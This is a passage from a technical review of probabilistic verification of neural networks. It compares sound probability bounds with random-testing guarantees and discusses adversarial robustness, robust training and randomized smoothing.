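| Handwritten digits, two convolutional layers with 32 channels | 784 | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, hardest network | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

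On the six-layer digit network, the ordered rule settled all 30 problems in an average of six seconds each. PV settled seven, averaging 92 seconds, and PROVEN also settled seven, averaging 0.02 seconds. On each of the 22 image networks, PROVEN settled at least as many problems with a single pass as PV did by cutting the images into boxes.

The order reverses on ACAS Xu, where five inputs are few enough to split the input space into boxes. Each cut of a box tightens the bounds on every neuron, whereas splitting on a neuron leaves the input ranges unchanged. These regions also probably cross a great many neuron boundaries, since StarV needed 376,352 sets for one ACAS Xu network. PV was also better on a benchmark with four inputs, where it settled every instance in 0.08 seconds on average.

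The number of inputs doesn't fully explain which method does better, though. On a set of control problems with two to five inputs, BaB-prob settled every instance and PV settled 92%. The advantage of boxes is clearly gone by 30 inputs, but these benchmarks don't show exactly where it ends.

### Why polytopes lead back to sampling

The probability of a box is a product with one factor per input, but each side of a polytope can depend on every input. PROVEN can still use a formula because it handles only one side, whereas each neuron split in BaB-prob adds another side. After 20 splits, BaB-prob needs the probability that 21 correlated sums all have the right sign. No general formula exists for that probability, and computing a polytope's volume exactly is #P-hard.

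The sound bounds that are quick to compute are too loose. For example, the probability that 21 conditions all hold is at most the probability of the least likely one, which the Gaussian formula gives. But if BaB-prob makes 10 successive splits, each dividing the inputs about evenly, it can end up with 1,024 branches. This rule could give each branch an upper bound of one half, for a total of 512, when the branches' true probabilities add up to at most 1.

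This is why Wang and Tsiotras resorted to sampling, with 100,000 random inputs for each branch probability, which made BaB-prob's bounds statistical. They bound the chance of a wrong answer with Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about sums of random variables:

P(error) ≤ exp(−N·m² / (2V + 2m/3))

Here N is 100,000, m is the margin by which the estimated total clears the threshold, and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all branches, where p is a branch's probability. V cannot exceed 1 when the total is at most 1, so a margin of 0.014 is always enough for 99.99% confidence. For example, if the threshold is 0.95, an estimated lower bound of 0.964 is enough. Confidence exceeded 99.99% in over 99.5% of the problems that BaB-prob settled, and Wang and Tsiotras also counted the rest as successes.

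The true confidence may be somewhat lower. The formula requires the true branch probabilities, but Wang and Tsiotras had to use estimates. It also assumes one test per answer, whereas BaB-prob checks its totals after every split and can continue until the confidence is high enough, which gives it more chances to stop on a lucky estimate. This probably changed few answers, since most problems must have cleared the threshold easily, but it makes the stated confidence approximate.

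Sampling also limits what BaB-prob can show about rare failures. Suppose the requirement is a probability of at least 0.999999 and all 100,000 samples pass. The formula gives a confidence of only 14%, and reaching 99.99% would take about six million samples for each probability. A version that computed the probabilities exactly wouldn't have this problem.

Even the check of BaB-prob's answers relied on sampling. Wang and Tsiotras took the "ground truth" for 60 toy networks from SaVer, a toolbox that runs the network on random inputs. Its error was below 0.1 percentage points at 99.99% confidence. BaB-prob's answers matched SaVer's on all 60 networks.

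### How exact the other polytope methods are

StarV's splitting is exact, but its probabilities are most likely estimates too, although StarV describes the full calculation as exact. Tran writes the probabilities as integrals of a Gaussian density over a region with linear constraints. The usual numerical methods for such integrals, by Alan Genz and Zdravko Botev, use random or quasi-random points when there are more than a few dimensions.

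The published figures suggest that the errors can matter. For the ACAS Xu network with 376,352 sets, StarV's exact violation probability is 0.00000907. At that rate, 10 million random inputs should produce about 90 violations, but Tran and colleagues report a sampled rate of 0.0000004, or four violations. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Either the numerical integration went wrong when it added up 80,621 tiny probabilities, or the two calculations used different input distributions.

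A second network raises a similar doubt. StarV gives an exact violation probability of 0.9866 for Property 3 on network 1-7. When it dropped the least likely sets, its upper bound was 0.9853, but a valid upper bound cannot be below the exact value.

Tran's results for an adaptive cruise control system also conflict with each other. They concern the probability that two cars come too close within T steps and stay too close for the next five. The reported range is 0.01902 to 0.01907 for T = 20, but 0.0121 to 0.0125 for T = 30. Anything that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30, so the probability for T = 30 cannot be lower if the system and starting conditions are the same.

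Linear bounds and ProbStars start from a bounded region, but a Gaussian is unbounded, so even perfect integration over the region would miss the tails. Wang and Tsiotras cut off the outermost 0.3% of the noise, which makes little difference at a threshold of 0.95. In StarV's test on network 1-6, the region contained 98.66% of the distribution. Counting the inputs outside it as possible violations raises the upper bound on the violation probability from 0.0009% to 1.34%.

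Zhang and colleagues use sampling more carefully. Their tool uses random points to choose which part to split and to estimate when the polytopes are large enough. Before it returns "true", it computes their exact volume and continues splitting if that is too small, so the answer is sound. But exact volume computation is practical only in low dimensions, and the coverage figures for handwritten digits are estimates.

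| Method | Pieces | How it gets their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| PV | Boxes | Formula |
| PROVEN | One side of a flat cut | Formula |
| ProbStar | Polytopes | Numerical integration, probably with random points |
| Preimage approximation | Polytopes | Random samples, with an exact volume before answering "true" |
| BaB-prob | Polytopes | Random samples |

Of the four neuron-based methods, PROVEN is thus the only one that can practically compute sound bounds at the scale of images. It is also the only one that never splits a neuron.

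### What the 2026 methods change

Li and colleagues avoid sampled probabilities in their probabilistic hulls only by returning to boxes, and the number of boxes still grows exponentially in the worst case. They propose more flexible shapes as future work. Fewer of these might be needed, but their probabilities would again be harder to compute.

In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) describe each input by a list of intervals, with a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each interval. An imprecise copula limits how strongly the inputs can depend on one another. They pass both descriptions through linear and activation layers without using random samples or polytopes, and the final bounds hold for every input distribution that fits both descriptions.

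In the two-input example, a violation requires both x1 and x2 to exceed 0.5. Suppose each has a 50% chance of doing so. If the inputs are independent, the violation probability is at most 0.25. If their dependence is unknown, the probability could be as high as 0.5, so a sound upper bound must be at least 0.5.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave implementing and testing this approach to future work. It also looks computationally demanding. To add n variables, their rule combines every interval of each variable with every interval of the others, and the bound for each combination is a sum over 2^n corners. With ten intervals per input, five inputs give 100,000 combinations and 784 inputs give 10^784. A practical tool would have to merge nearly all of them, which would loosen the bounds.

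Sampling has also spread to yes-or-no verification. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari uses random inputs to estimate the ranges of values inside the network and feeds them into linear bound propagation. The estimated ranges are narrower than the guaranteed ones, so the final bounds are tighter and verification takes less computation. But the samples may miss an extreme value, so a "holds" answer is correct only with a stated probability.

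## The view that random testing already gives the guarantee

If a statistical guarantee is good enough, a tester can draw random inputs, run the network on them and count the failures, which is much simpler than using boxes or polytopes. The tester needs no access to the weights and can treat any architecture the same way. A larger network makes each test slower but doesn't increase the number of tests needed. On this view, sound bounds on the probability of failure lag behind because hardly anyone needs them.

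BaB-prob's results are good evidence for this view. It left two thirds of the problems on the hardest CIFAR-10 network undecided. If a property holds on all of 185 random inputs, we can be 99.99% confident that it holds with probability at least 0.95, and 500 inputs are more than enough even if it fails on five. Running a network of this size 500 times takes about a second. Since Wang and Tsiotras used sampling too, BaB-prob's answers were no more certain than those from direct testing.

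### How many tests it takes

Let p be the violation probability, and draw n independent inputs from the input distribution. The chance that all of them pass is

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

If p were greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this chance would be less than δ. So if all n tests pass, we can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

To show that p is at most 0.001 with 99.9% confidence, we need about 6,900 tests (ln(1000)/0.001). If the test plan allows one failure, the number rises to 9,230.

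Estimating p takes more tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the observed share of failures q can stray from p:

P(|q − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An estimate within ±0.01 at 99.9% confidence therefore takes about 38,000 tests, and one within ±0.001 takes 3.8 million. The second formula requires so many more tests because it must hold for every p, including values near 0.5, where the share of failures varies most from one sample to the next. When p is close to zero, the share hardly varies, so far fewer tests are enough to show that p is small.

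### How PROVERO decides with fewer samples

Often the user only wants to know which side of a threshold p is on. To distinguish p ≤ θ from p > θ + η, where η is the margin of error, PROVERO uses a series of simpler tests. Each of them has a lower threshold θ1 and an upper threshold θ2 and draws

N = (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² · ln(1/δ)

inputs. The test then compares the share of failures with a cutoff between θ1 and θ2. It returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p is at most θ1, and "no" with probability at least 1 − δ if p is above θ2. The further apart the two thresholds are, the fewer samples it needs.

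Baluta and colleagues give an example with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and a true p of 0.3. By their formula, separating 0.1 from 0.101 directly would take about 4.6 million samples at 99% confidence. PROVERO instead begins with thresholds that are far apart:

1. Test 0 against 0.1. A "yes" here would show that p is below θ.
2. Test 0.101 against 1. A "no" would show that p is above θ + η.
3. If neither test settles the question, halve both gaps, keeping the ends next to θ fixed, and repeat.
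4. Once the gaps are as narrow as η, test θ against θ + η directly.

Since 0.3 is far from 0.1, one of the cheap tests soon succeeds, and PROVERO finishes after 4,246 samples.

These shortcuts didn't help much in the main experiments. For networks that read handwritten digits, Baluta and colleagues used θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and 99% confidence, and reported that PROVERO needed 687 times fewer samples than plain estimation. But the median run took 83,121 samples, exactly the number their formula gives for running every intermediate test and then the final one. So the shortcuts saved no samples in a typical run, and going straight to the final test would have taken only about 19,000. The factor of 687 comes from the comparison with plain estimation, which doesn't take into account how small the threshold is. Baluta and colleagues also calculated the sample count for plain estimation with a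 formula that requires six times as many samples as Hoeffding's inequality.

Because of the margin, a "yes" with these settings shows only that p is at most 0.0011, which is 11 times the threshold. About 4,200 tests without a failure would show the same.

The experiments show that sampling works on large networks. Baluta and colleagues tested 33 digit networks with up to about 90,000 hidden neurons and five image classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden neurons, including VGG16 and ResNet50. Their tool, PROVERO, gave a definite answer in more than 95% of nearly 37,000 cases. ERAN, then a leading yes-or-no tool, timed out on all five large classifiers. On the digit networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images once pixels could change by more than 0.05. However, ERAN had the harder task of proving that no input fails. Yes-or-no tools have also improved since then, as α,β-CROWN's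 proofs for VGGNet-16 show.

PROVERO can also test randomized networks. PixelDP, a defense against adversarial inputs, adds noise inside the network and guarantees that the label stays the same within a certain distance of an image. At five times that distance, PROVERO returned "yes" for a threshold of 1% and a margin of 1%, so with 99% confidence, at most 2% of the inputs there change the label. ERAN could not analyze such a network.

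Random testing may give some information about deliberate attacks. For each image, Baluta and colleagues found the largest perturbation at which PROVERO still certified a low failure rate, and the smallest at which a standard attack called PGD succeeded. The correlation between these two sizes averaged 0.86 across the networks, with 25 images for each network. This suggests that random failure rates can help rank images by how hard they are to attack, but a low rate does not rule out an attack on any particular image.

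### Mapping the regions that are probably safe

A failure rate doesn't show where the failures are, which a developer may want to know to retrain the network. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ε-ProVe, which maps the safe regions by replacing the bound propagation in ordinary input splitting with random samples.

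ε-ProVe draws n random inputs from each box and runs the network on them. It marks the box as safe if all n inputs satisfy the property and as unsafe if all n violate it. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and repeats the procedure on both halves, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

A box marked as safe can still contain failures. The guarantee is that at least a share R of its volume is safe, and for a single box it holds with confidence 1 − R^n, where n is the number of samples. This is the zero-failure formula with R in place of 1 − p. For R = 99.5% and 99.9% confidence, one box needs about 1,400 samples. For the guarantee to hold for 10,000 boxes at once, each box needs about 3,200. The number rises slowly because the chance of a mistake in any one box shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

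The proof counts only the boxes that ε-ProVe returns. Counting every box it tests, including those it later cuts, would be safer, since each test is another chance for a bad box to pass by luck. The change would probably make little practical difference, because Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 samples per box, which is enough for about 41,000 tested boxes.

On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe marked 78.5% of the input region as safe in 0.4 seconds. The exact figure was 79.1% and took almost four hours to compute. On ACAS Xu network 3.3, which has no violations of Property 2, ε-ProVe needed only one box and finished in 0.4 seconds. It found no violations in 3,500 samples, which by the zero-failure formula gives 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is below 0.2%. CountingProVe, the same group's earlier tool, had taken four hours to produce a much looser bound.

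A user who wants only the failure rate doesn't need a map of the safe inputs. For ACAS Xu network 2.1, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to find 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.47% of the region. The boxes may contain some failures, so the upper bound on the violation probability is about 3%. Testing a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate of 0.75%.

### Bounding the outputs with scenario methods

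Another family of sampling methods looks for a set that contains nearly all of the network's outputs. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents one example, the toolbox that supplied the correct answers for BaB-prob's toy networks. It measures how far each sampled output lies from the edge of the permitted set, with negative distances for outputs inside it. The property holds when the distance is at most zero. The distances also show how much the permitted set would have to grow to contain, say, 99% of the outputs.

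SAVER offers two ways to draw conclusions from these distances. The first uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which requires the same number of samples as the estimation formula above. Its error limit holds for every distance at once, so a user can look at the results before choosing how much to enlarge or shrink the set.

The second is scenario optimization. In general, this means choosing the best solution that satisfies a requirement on every random sample, then bounding how often the solution fails on new inputs. In SAVER, the solution is simply the smallest enlargement that contains all the sampled outputs. At most a share Δ of new outputs will fall outside the enlarged set, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least

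(1/Δ) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/δ) + k)

where k is the number of quantities being adjusted, here one. For Δ = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, this gives 1,251 samples. The zero-failure formula requires only about 690 for the same guarantee, because it is tailored to this simple case.

In one test, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues examined a whole control system, in which a network steered a simulated Cessna along a runway using noisy camera images. After 100 meters, the aircraft had to be within one meter of the centerline with probability at least 0.9. They ran the simulator 381 times in two hours and found that the system did not meet this requirement. For the system to meet it, the limit would have to be 1.9 meters according to the DKW method, or 2.25 meters according to the scenario method.

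With 381 runs, the DKW estimate could be off by 0.1, so the probability that the aircraft stays within 1.9 meters might be only 0.8. The scenario method guarantees a probability of at least 0.9 for its wider limit. Each result holds with 99.9% confidence. SAVER only had to run the simulator to get them, whereas a bound propagation tool would have to analyze the camera images and the aircraft's motion along with the network.

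### What conformal prediction guarantees

NNV's conformal mode also bounds the outputs. It scores each of m random calibration inputs, for example by the distance between the network's actual output and a predicted one, and uses the r-th smallest score as a limit. If the next input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to land in any position among the others, so it stays within the limit with probability at least r/(m + 1).

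This probability is an average over all possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set could produce a limit that is too low. NNV therefore uses a guarantee with two levels:

P( P(a new output lies in the set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is over the choice of calibration inputs, and the inner one is over the new input. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,230 calibration inputs to get 99.9% for both. A test plan that allows one failure needs exactly that many tests, so NNV probably sets the limit at the second-highest score.

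To verify a property, NNV trains a small substitute network to imitate the original and computes a set that contains all of the substitute's outputs. It then uses conformal prediction to bound the difference between the two networks, and enlarges the set by that bound. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, NNV returns "holds". Tumlin and colleagues tried this on three properties of TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images, and NNV returned "holds" for all three in about two minutes each. Each property could still fail on one random input in 1,000.

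For one property, it would be easier to run 6,900 direct tests, which give the same guarantee if they all pass. The conformal set is useful when there are many properties, because the user can check all of them against the same set without loss of confidence. NNV can also use the set in later steps of its analysis.

A single set is especially useful for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. If each pixel had its own guarantee of being wrong on at most 0.1% of inputs, the bounds for an image of 720 by 960 pixels would add up to 691. Since a probability can't exceed 1, they would guarantee nothing about the image as a whole. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, avoid this by bounding the entire output at once. With 8,000 calibration inputs, they guaranteed 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence for networks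 with 5 to 15 million parameters, in an average of 6 to 18 minutes. A network with 66 million parameters took only 3.5 minutes, mainly because they lowered the coverage to 99%, which requires 921 calibration inputs.

The table compares the number of samples each method needs for a target of 0.001 at 99.9% confidence.

| Method | What it establishes | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tests without a failure | At most 0.1% of inputs break the property | About 6,900 |
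| Conformal prediction in NNV | At most 0.1% of outputs fall outside the computed set | 9,230 |
| Scenario method in SAVER | At most 0.1% of outputs fall outside the enlarged set | 12,510 |
| DKW method in SAVER | The violation probability to within ±0.001 | About 3.8 million |

### No failures or very few

Downing and Bultan's main objection is that sampling cannot distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails very rarely. Defenders of sampling can accept this and reply that the distinction matters only for the yes-or-no question. If a requirement allows one failure in 1,000, a network meets it whether its true failure rate is zero or one in a million. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (2019), similarly suggest that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely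 inputs.

Random testing can give the guarantee only if the required failure probability is large enough to test. Halving that probability doubles the number of tests needed, and Mangal and colleagues warn that unlikely violations could take a prohibitive number of samples. Plain sampling usually can't verify failure rates as low as one in a billion.

Both papers therefore recommend combining sampling with symbolic analysis. Downing and Bultan expect sampling to be much faster where failures are fairly common, and symbolic methods to be needed where a network is perfectly or almost perfectly robust. The simplest combination is to prove part of the input region safe and sample only from the rest. If the rest has probability u and n samples from it all pass, the violation probability is at most

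u · ln(1/δ) / n

For the network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), interval bounds prove three quarters of the unit square safe. If a thousand random samples from the remaining quarter all pass, the probability of failure over the whole square is at most 0.0017 with 99.9% confidence, compared with 0.007 if the samples come from the whole square. So sound bounds can make sampling more efficient even when they are loose.

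### Certainty and high confidence

Another objection is that high confidence isn't certainty, which is why Boetius and colleagues prefer sound bounds in high-risk applications. Vorobyov and Ilyushin go further and call standard testing fundamentally insufficient where errors are intolerable, because each test covers only one input. They are right if no input may fail. But when the inputs are random, the results support the conclusion that only a small share of the untested inputs can fail.

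Defenders of sampling also point out that much higher confidence requires relatively few extra tests. The number of tests is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the chance of a wrong conclusion, so reducing δ from one in 1,000 to one in a billion only triples the number of tests. For a violation probability of 0.001, that means about 20,700 tests instead of 6,900.

Proofs produced by real software can also be wrong. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) acknowledges that "few or none" of the submitted tools were sound once rounding errors are considered. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. These totals include "violated" answers without a valid counterexample, so they don't show how many false proofs there were. Still, a one-in-a-billion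 chance that the samples were misleading is probably much smaller than the chance of a bug in a complicated verifier. A program that draws inputs and counts failures is also far easier to check.

However, the program has to draw the right inputs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for statistical certification in AI regulation because it works on large models without access to their internals, but concedes that the result depends on how the inputs are sampled. Sound probability bounds have the same weakness because they also assume a particular input distribution.

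The case for certainty is weaker because sound tools can't reach the small probabilities that high-risk applications require. On ACAS Xu network 3.3, PV's upper bound after a minute was still four times as high as the one ε-ProVe got from samples in under a second. A sound bound is worth the extra computation if a regulator insists on certainty, or if the network is small enough for an exact answer. For moderate failure rates in larger networks, sampling is usually the better choice.

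### Many tests, and tests chosen after seeing the results

Each statistical guarantee has a chance of up to δ of being wrong, and these chances add up. A company that runs 1,000 separate checks at 99.9% confidence could expect up to one wrong conclusion. To have 99.9% confidence in all 1,000 together, it can divide δ by 1,000. This doubles the number of tests per check, from about 6,900 to 13,800 for a violation probability of 0.001. The checks can share the same random inputs, because the chance of any error is at most the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the checks are independent.

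A more serious problem arises when the results influence which tests count. Suppose a network fails on one input in 1,000. It has a 0.1% chance of passing 6,900 tests. If a developer repeats the whole series up to 100 times and reports the first clean run, the chance of getting one rises to almost 10%. The same happens if the developer trains 100 equally flawed networks and reports only the one that passes.

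PROVERO avoids this by fixing the maximum number of hypothesis tests in advance and dividing δ among them. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the developer can allow an error of δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. The total never exceeds δ, and at a violation probability of 0.001, each new attempt needs only about 700 more random tests than the last.

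Dividing δ doesn't help if the developer retrains a network on the inputs it failed and then retests it on the same inputs. The formulas assume that the test inputs are independent of the network, which is no longer true after retraining. The network may have learned those inputs without getting any better on others, so the developer has to draw new ones. This takes almost no effort when the inputs are images with artificial noise, but it can be slow or expensive when each test requires a new recording or a long simulation.

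It is also hard to combine guarantees for the parts of a larger system. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems, but warns that they are difficult to integrate, especially when a system also contains traditional software. One reason is that each part changes the inputs of the next. If a vision network passes its output to a steering network, neither tests nor a sound bound on some other input distribution can establish how often the steering network will fail in the car. The developer can avoid this problem by testing the two networks together, as Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues did with the taxiing aircraft.

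## The view that only the worst case matters

Random testing can show that a network rarely fails on random inputs, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If only one version of a malicious program in a billion gets past a filter, the attacker only needs to find that one. On this view, yes-or-no verification came first because it addresses the right question, and probability bounds lag because a low failure rate gives little protection against an attacker.

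### Why security researchers distrust averages

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons for this view. It is a guide to testing defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network err. It calls robustness a "negative goal" because a defense is effective only if no attack can get past it. It also assumes that the attacker knows how the whole system works, apart from a few secrets that are easy to replace. Such an attacker can calculate how each small change to an input affects the network's scores, and use this to find a failure instead of relying on random sampling.

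Even a random search can succeed if the attacker can keep trying. An attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) describes this weakness in defenses that add randomness to the network, where repeated queries can give an attacker a better chance of success than a deterministic version of the same defense would.

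Carlini and colleagues give another reason, which applies even without an attacker. Random tests usually miss very rare failures, but a determined attacker may find them. If the attacker can't make the system fail, that is strong evidence that the system will also withstand random conditions its designers did not foresee. A proof that no input in a region breaks the property is stronger still, because the violation probability is then zero under every input distribution on that region, and nobody has to choose one.

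A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof because the attack itself may be poor. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats low worst-case risk as the ultimate goal and warns that testing with a fixed attack is relevant only if that attack would find the failures that exist. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that an average over many images, such as "90% robust accuracy", gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

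### How close the nearest failure is

The geometry of images makes the attacker's advantage very large. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n values, and the boundary between correct and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is a single Gaussian variable. If errors occur with probability μ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is therefore

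d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For μ = 0.001, d is about 3.1σ.

A typical noise vector has a length of about σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this is about 55σ, so the nearest error is about 18 times closer than a typical noisy image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this calculation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that the closeness of adversarial examples should not be surprising.

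| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | How many times longer typical noise is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1σ | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ | 9 |

Cutting the error rate a millionfold, from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, less than doubles the distance an attacker has to move an input to cause an error.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and used the PGD attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The typical noise vector was 31.4 long, but the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance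 of only 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

However, the formula gives no guarantee about the clean image if the boundary is curved. A CIFAR-10 network that errs only when the noise vector is longer than 57.6σ would still fail on about 0.1% of noisy images, but none of these errors would be near the clean image.

The guarantee that does hold for every network concerns the noisy images and comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states the inequality for σ = 1: if a set has probability Φ(a), then the points within a distance η of it have probability at least Φ(a + η). An error rate of 0.001 equals Φ(−3.09), so at least Φ(0), or half, of all noisy images are within 3.09σ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary.

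The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, because the length of typical noise grows with √n and the distance to the nearest error does not. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, typical noise is only about 2.2σ long, and a flat boundary with an error rate of 0.001 would be farther away than that. A low failure rate under noise is therefore more reassuring for small control networks, where sound probability bounds work best, than for image classifiers.

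### When nobody is attacking

Many failures are accidents. Carlini and colleagues themselves note that an attacker who tampers with road signs to fool a self-driving car, a standard example in this literature, may have little financial motive. Zhao's 2025 survey, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. Zhao argues that when nobody is attacking, it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold. Engineers already state many safety requirements this way. For example, the usual measure for a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system is the probability that it fails when needed.

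Mangal and colleagues add that training is random, so a trained network is very unlikely to be correct on every input. If so, almost every network would fail a worst-case requirement over the entire input space, and the requirement would give no way to rank them.

Probabilities are clearly in demand, then, but most of the research that provides them does not produce sound bounds. Zhao's table of methods for evaluating probabilistic robustness lists 15 papers from 2019 to 2024. Only three, including PROVEN, analyze how inputs or uncertainty pass through the network's layers. Most of the others estimate the probability from random samples.

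### Training networks to fail rarely

The choice between the two views also affects how developers train networks. In adversarial training, they look for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then train the network on the altered image. This is the most effective empirical defense, but it usually makes the network less accurate on unaltered images.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, consider this too conservative because it gives a few rare perturbations so much influence. They count an image as a failure only if

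P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) > ρ

where h is the classifier, x the image, y its correct label, δ a random perturbation and ρ the share of errors that the user tolerates. This condition is hard to train on directly, so they draw random perturbations and minimize the average loss over roughly the worst share ρ of them.

They also prove that the tolerance ρ can make a large difference in high dimensions. For a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds of points, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, where d is the number of input dimensions, but does not shrink at ρ = 0. This is because an attacker can use the whole permitted change to push an input towards the boundary, whereas most of a random change points in other directions.

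Their CIFAR-10 experiment allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Training method | Correct on clean images | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Correct under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Both sides can cite these results, because the new method avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy and did best on random perturbations but gave no protection against an attacker.

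Adversarial training lost much less accuracy on two other datasets, so the accuracy argument depends heavily on the task. On handwritten digits, PGD training came within 0.2 percentage points of the new method's accuracy on both clean images and random perturbations, and it was correct under attack on 94% of images, compared with 26% for the new method. On photographs of house numbers, an adversarial method called DALE was about one point less accurate than the new method on clean images and 2.6 points less accurate on random perturbations, but it was correct under attack on 52% of images, compared with 3%.

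*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the case for tolerating a few errors, but the largest comparison so far favors adversarial training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 229 networks on seven datasets in *PRBench*, the first benchmark for probabilistic robustness, which compares training methods rather than verification tools. They found that adversarial training generally improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and they cautiously suggest that those methods may have little practical use.

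That conclusion depends partly on which images Zhang and colleagues count. Their probabilistic scores include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. On CIFAR-10, 98.0% of those images passed the 99% test after PGD training, compared with 94.9% after simple training on images with random noise. But the PGD network classified only 83.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.2% for the noise-trained network. Counting all test images reverses the order, with about 82% passing after PGD training and 89% after noise training.

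PGD training does give higher accuracy when the noise is stronger than expected. With noise four times as large, and again counting all test images, the network's average accuracy would be about 80% after PGD training and 66% after noise training. The method by Robey and colleagues did less well here than in their own experiments. The network trained with it passed the test on about 83% of all images, and training took twice as long as with PGD, although they had presented the method as needing much less computation.

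A hybrid called AT-PR trains on the adversarial example that lies in the largest region of failures. It reached 86.4% accuracy on clean images and 44% under the strongest attack, but training took five times as long as with PGD. Work on combining the two aims continues, for instance in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026).

### How randomized smoothing turns a probability into a worst-case guarantee

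Randomized smoothing uses random noise to rule out attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a second classifier g from it. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of that label under the noise, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other. Then no change to the image shorter than

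R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the label that g returns. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set pB to 1 − pA, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

An attacker who alters the image moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Suppose f errs on 0.1% of the copies. In the worst case, all of these errors lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the attack. The share of errors then rises to 1.8% if the image moves by σ, 14% if it moves by 2σ, and 50% only if it moves by 3.09σ.

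This is the same distance as in the isoperimetric calculation, where an error rate of 0.1% under noise suggests that the original network has an error about 3.1σ away. For the smoothed classifier, the same error rate proves that no attack within 3.1σ can change the label.

For example, let σ = 0.5 and suppose f labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "panda". We can then be 99.9% confident that the probability of "panda" is at least 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.1. A change of length 1.0, which is within this radius, could alter 1,000 pixels by eight brightness levels each.

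The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only 3.8σ at this confidence level, and 10,000 times as many copies would raise it to just 5.7σ.

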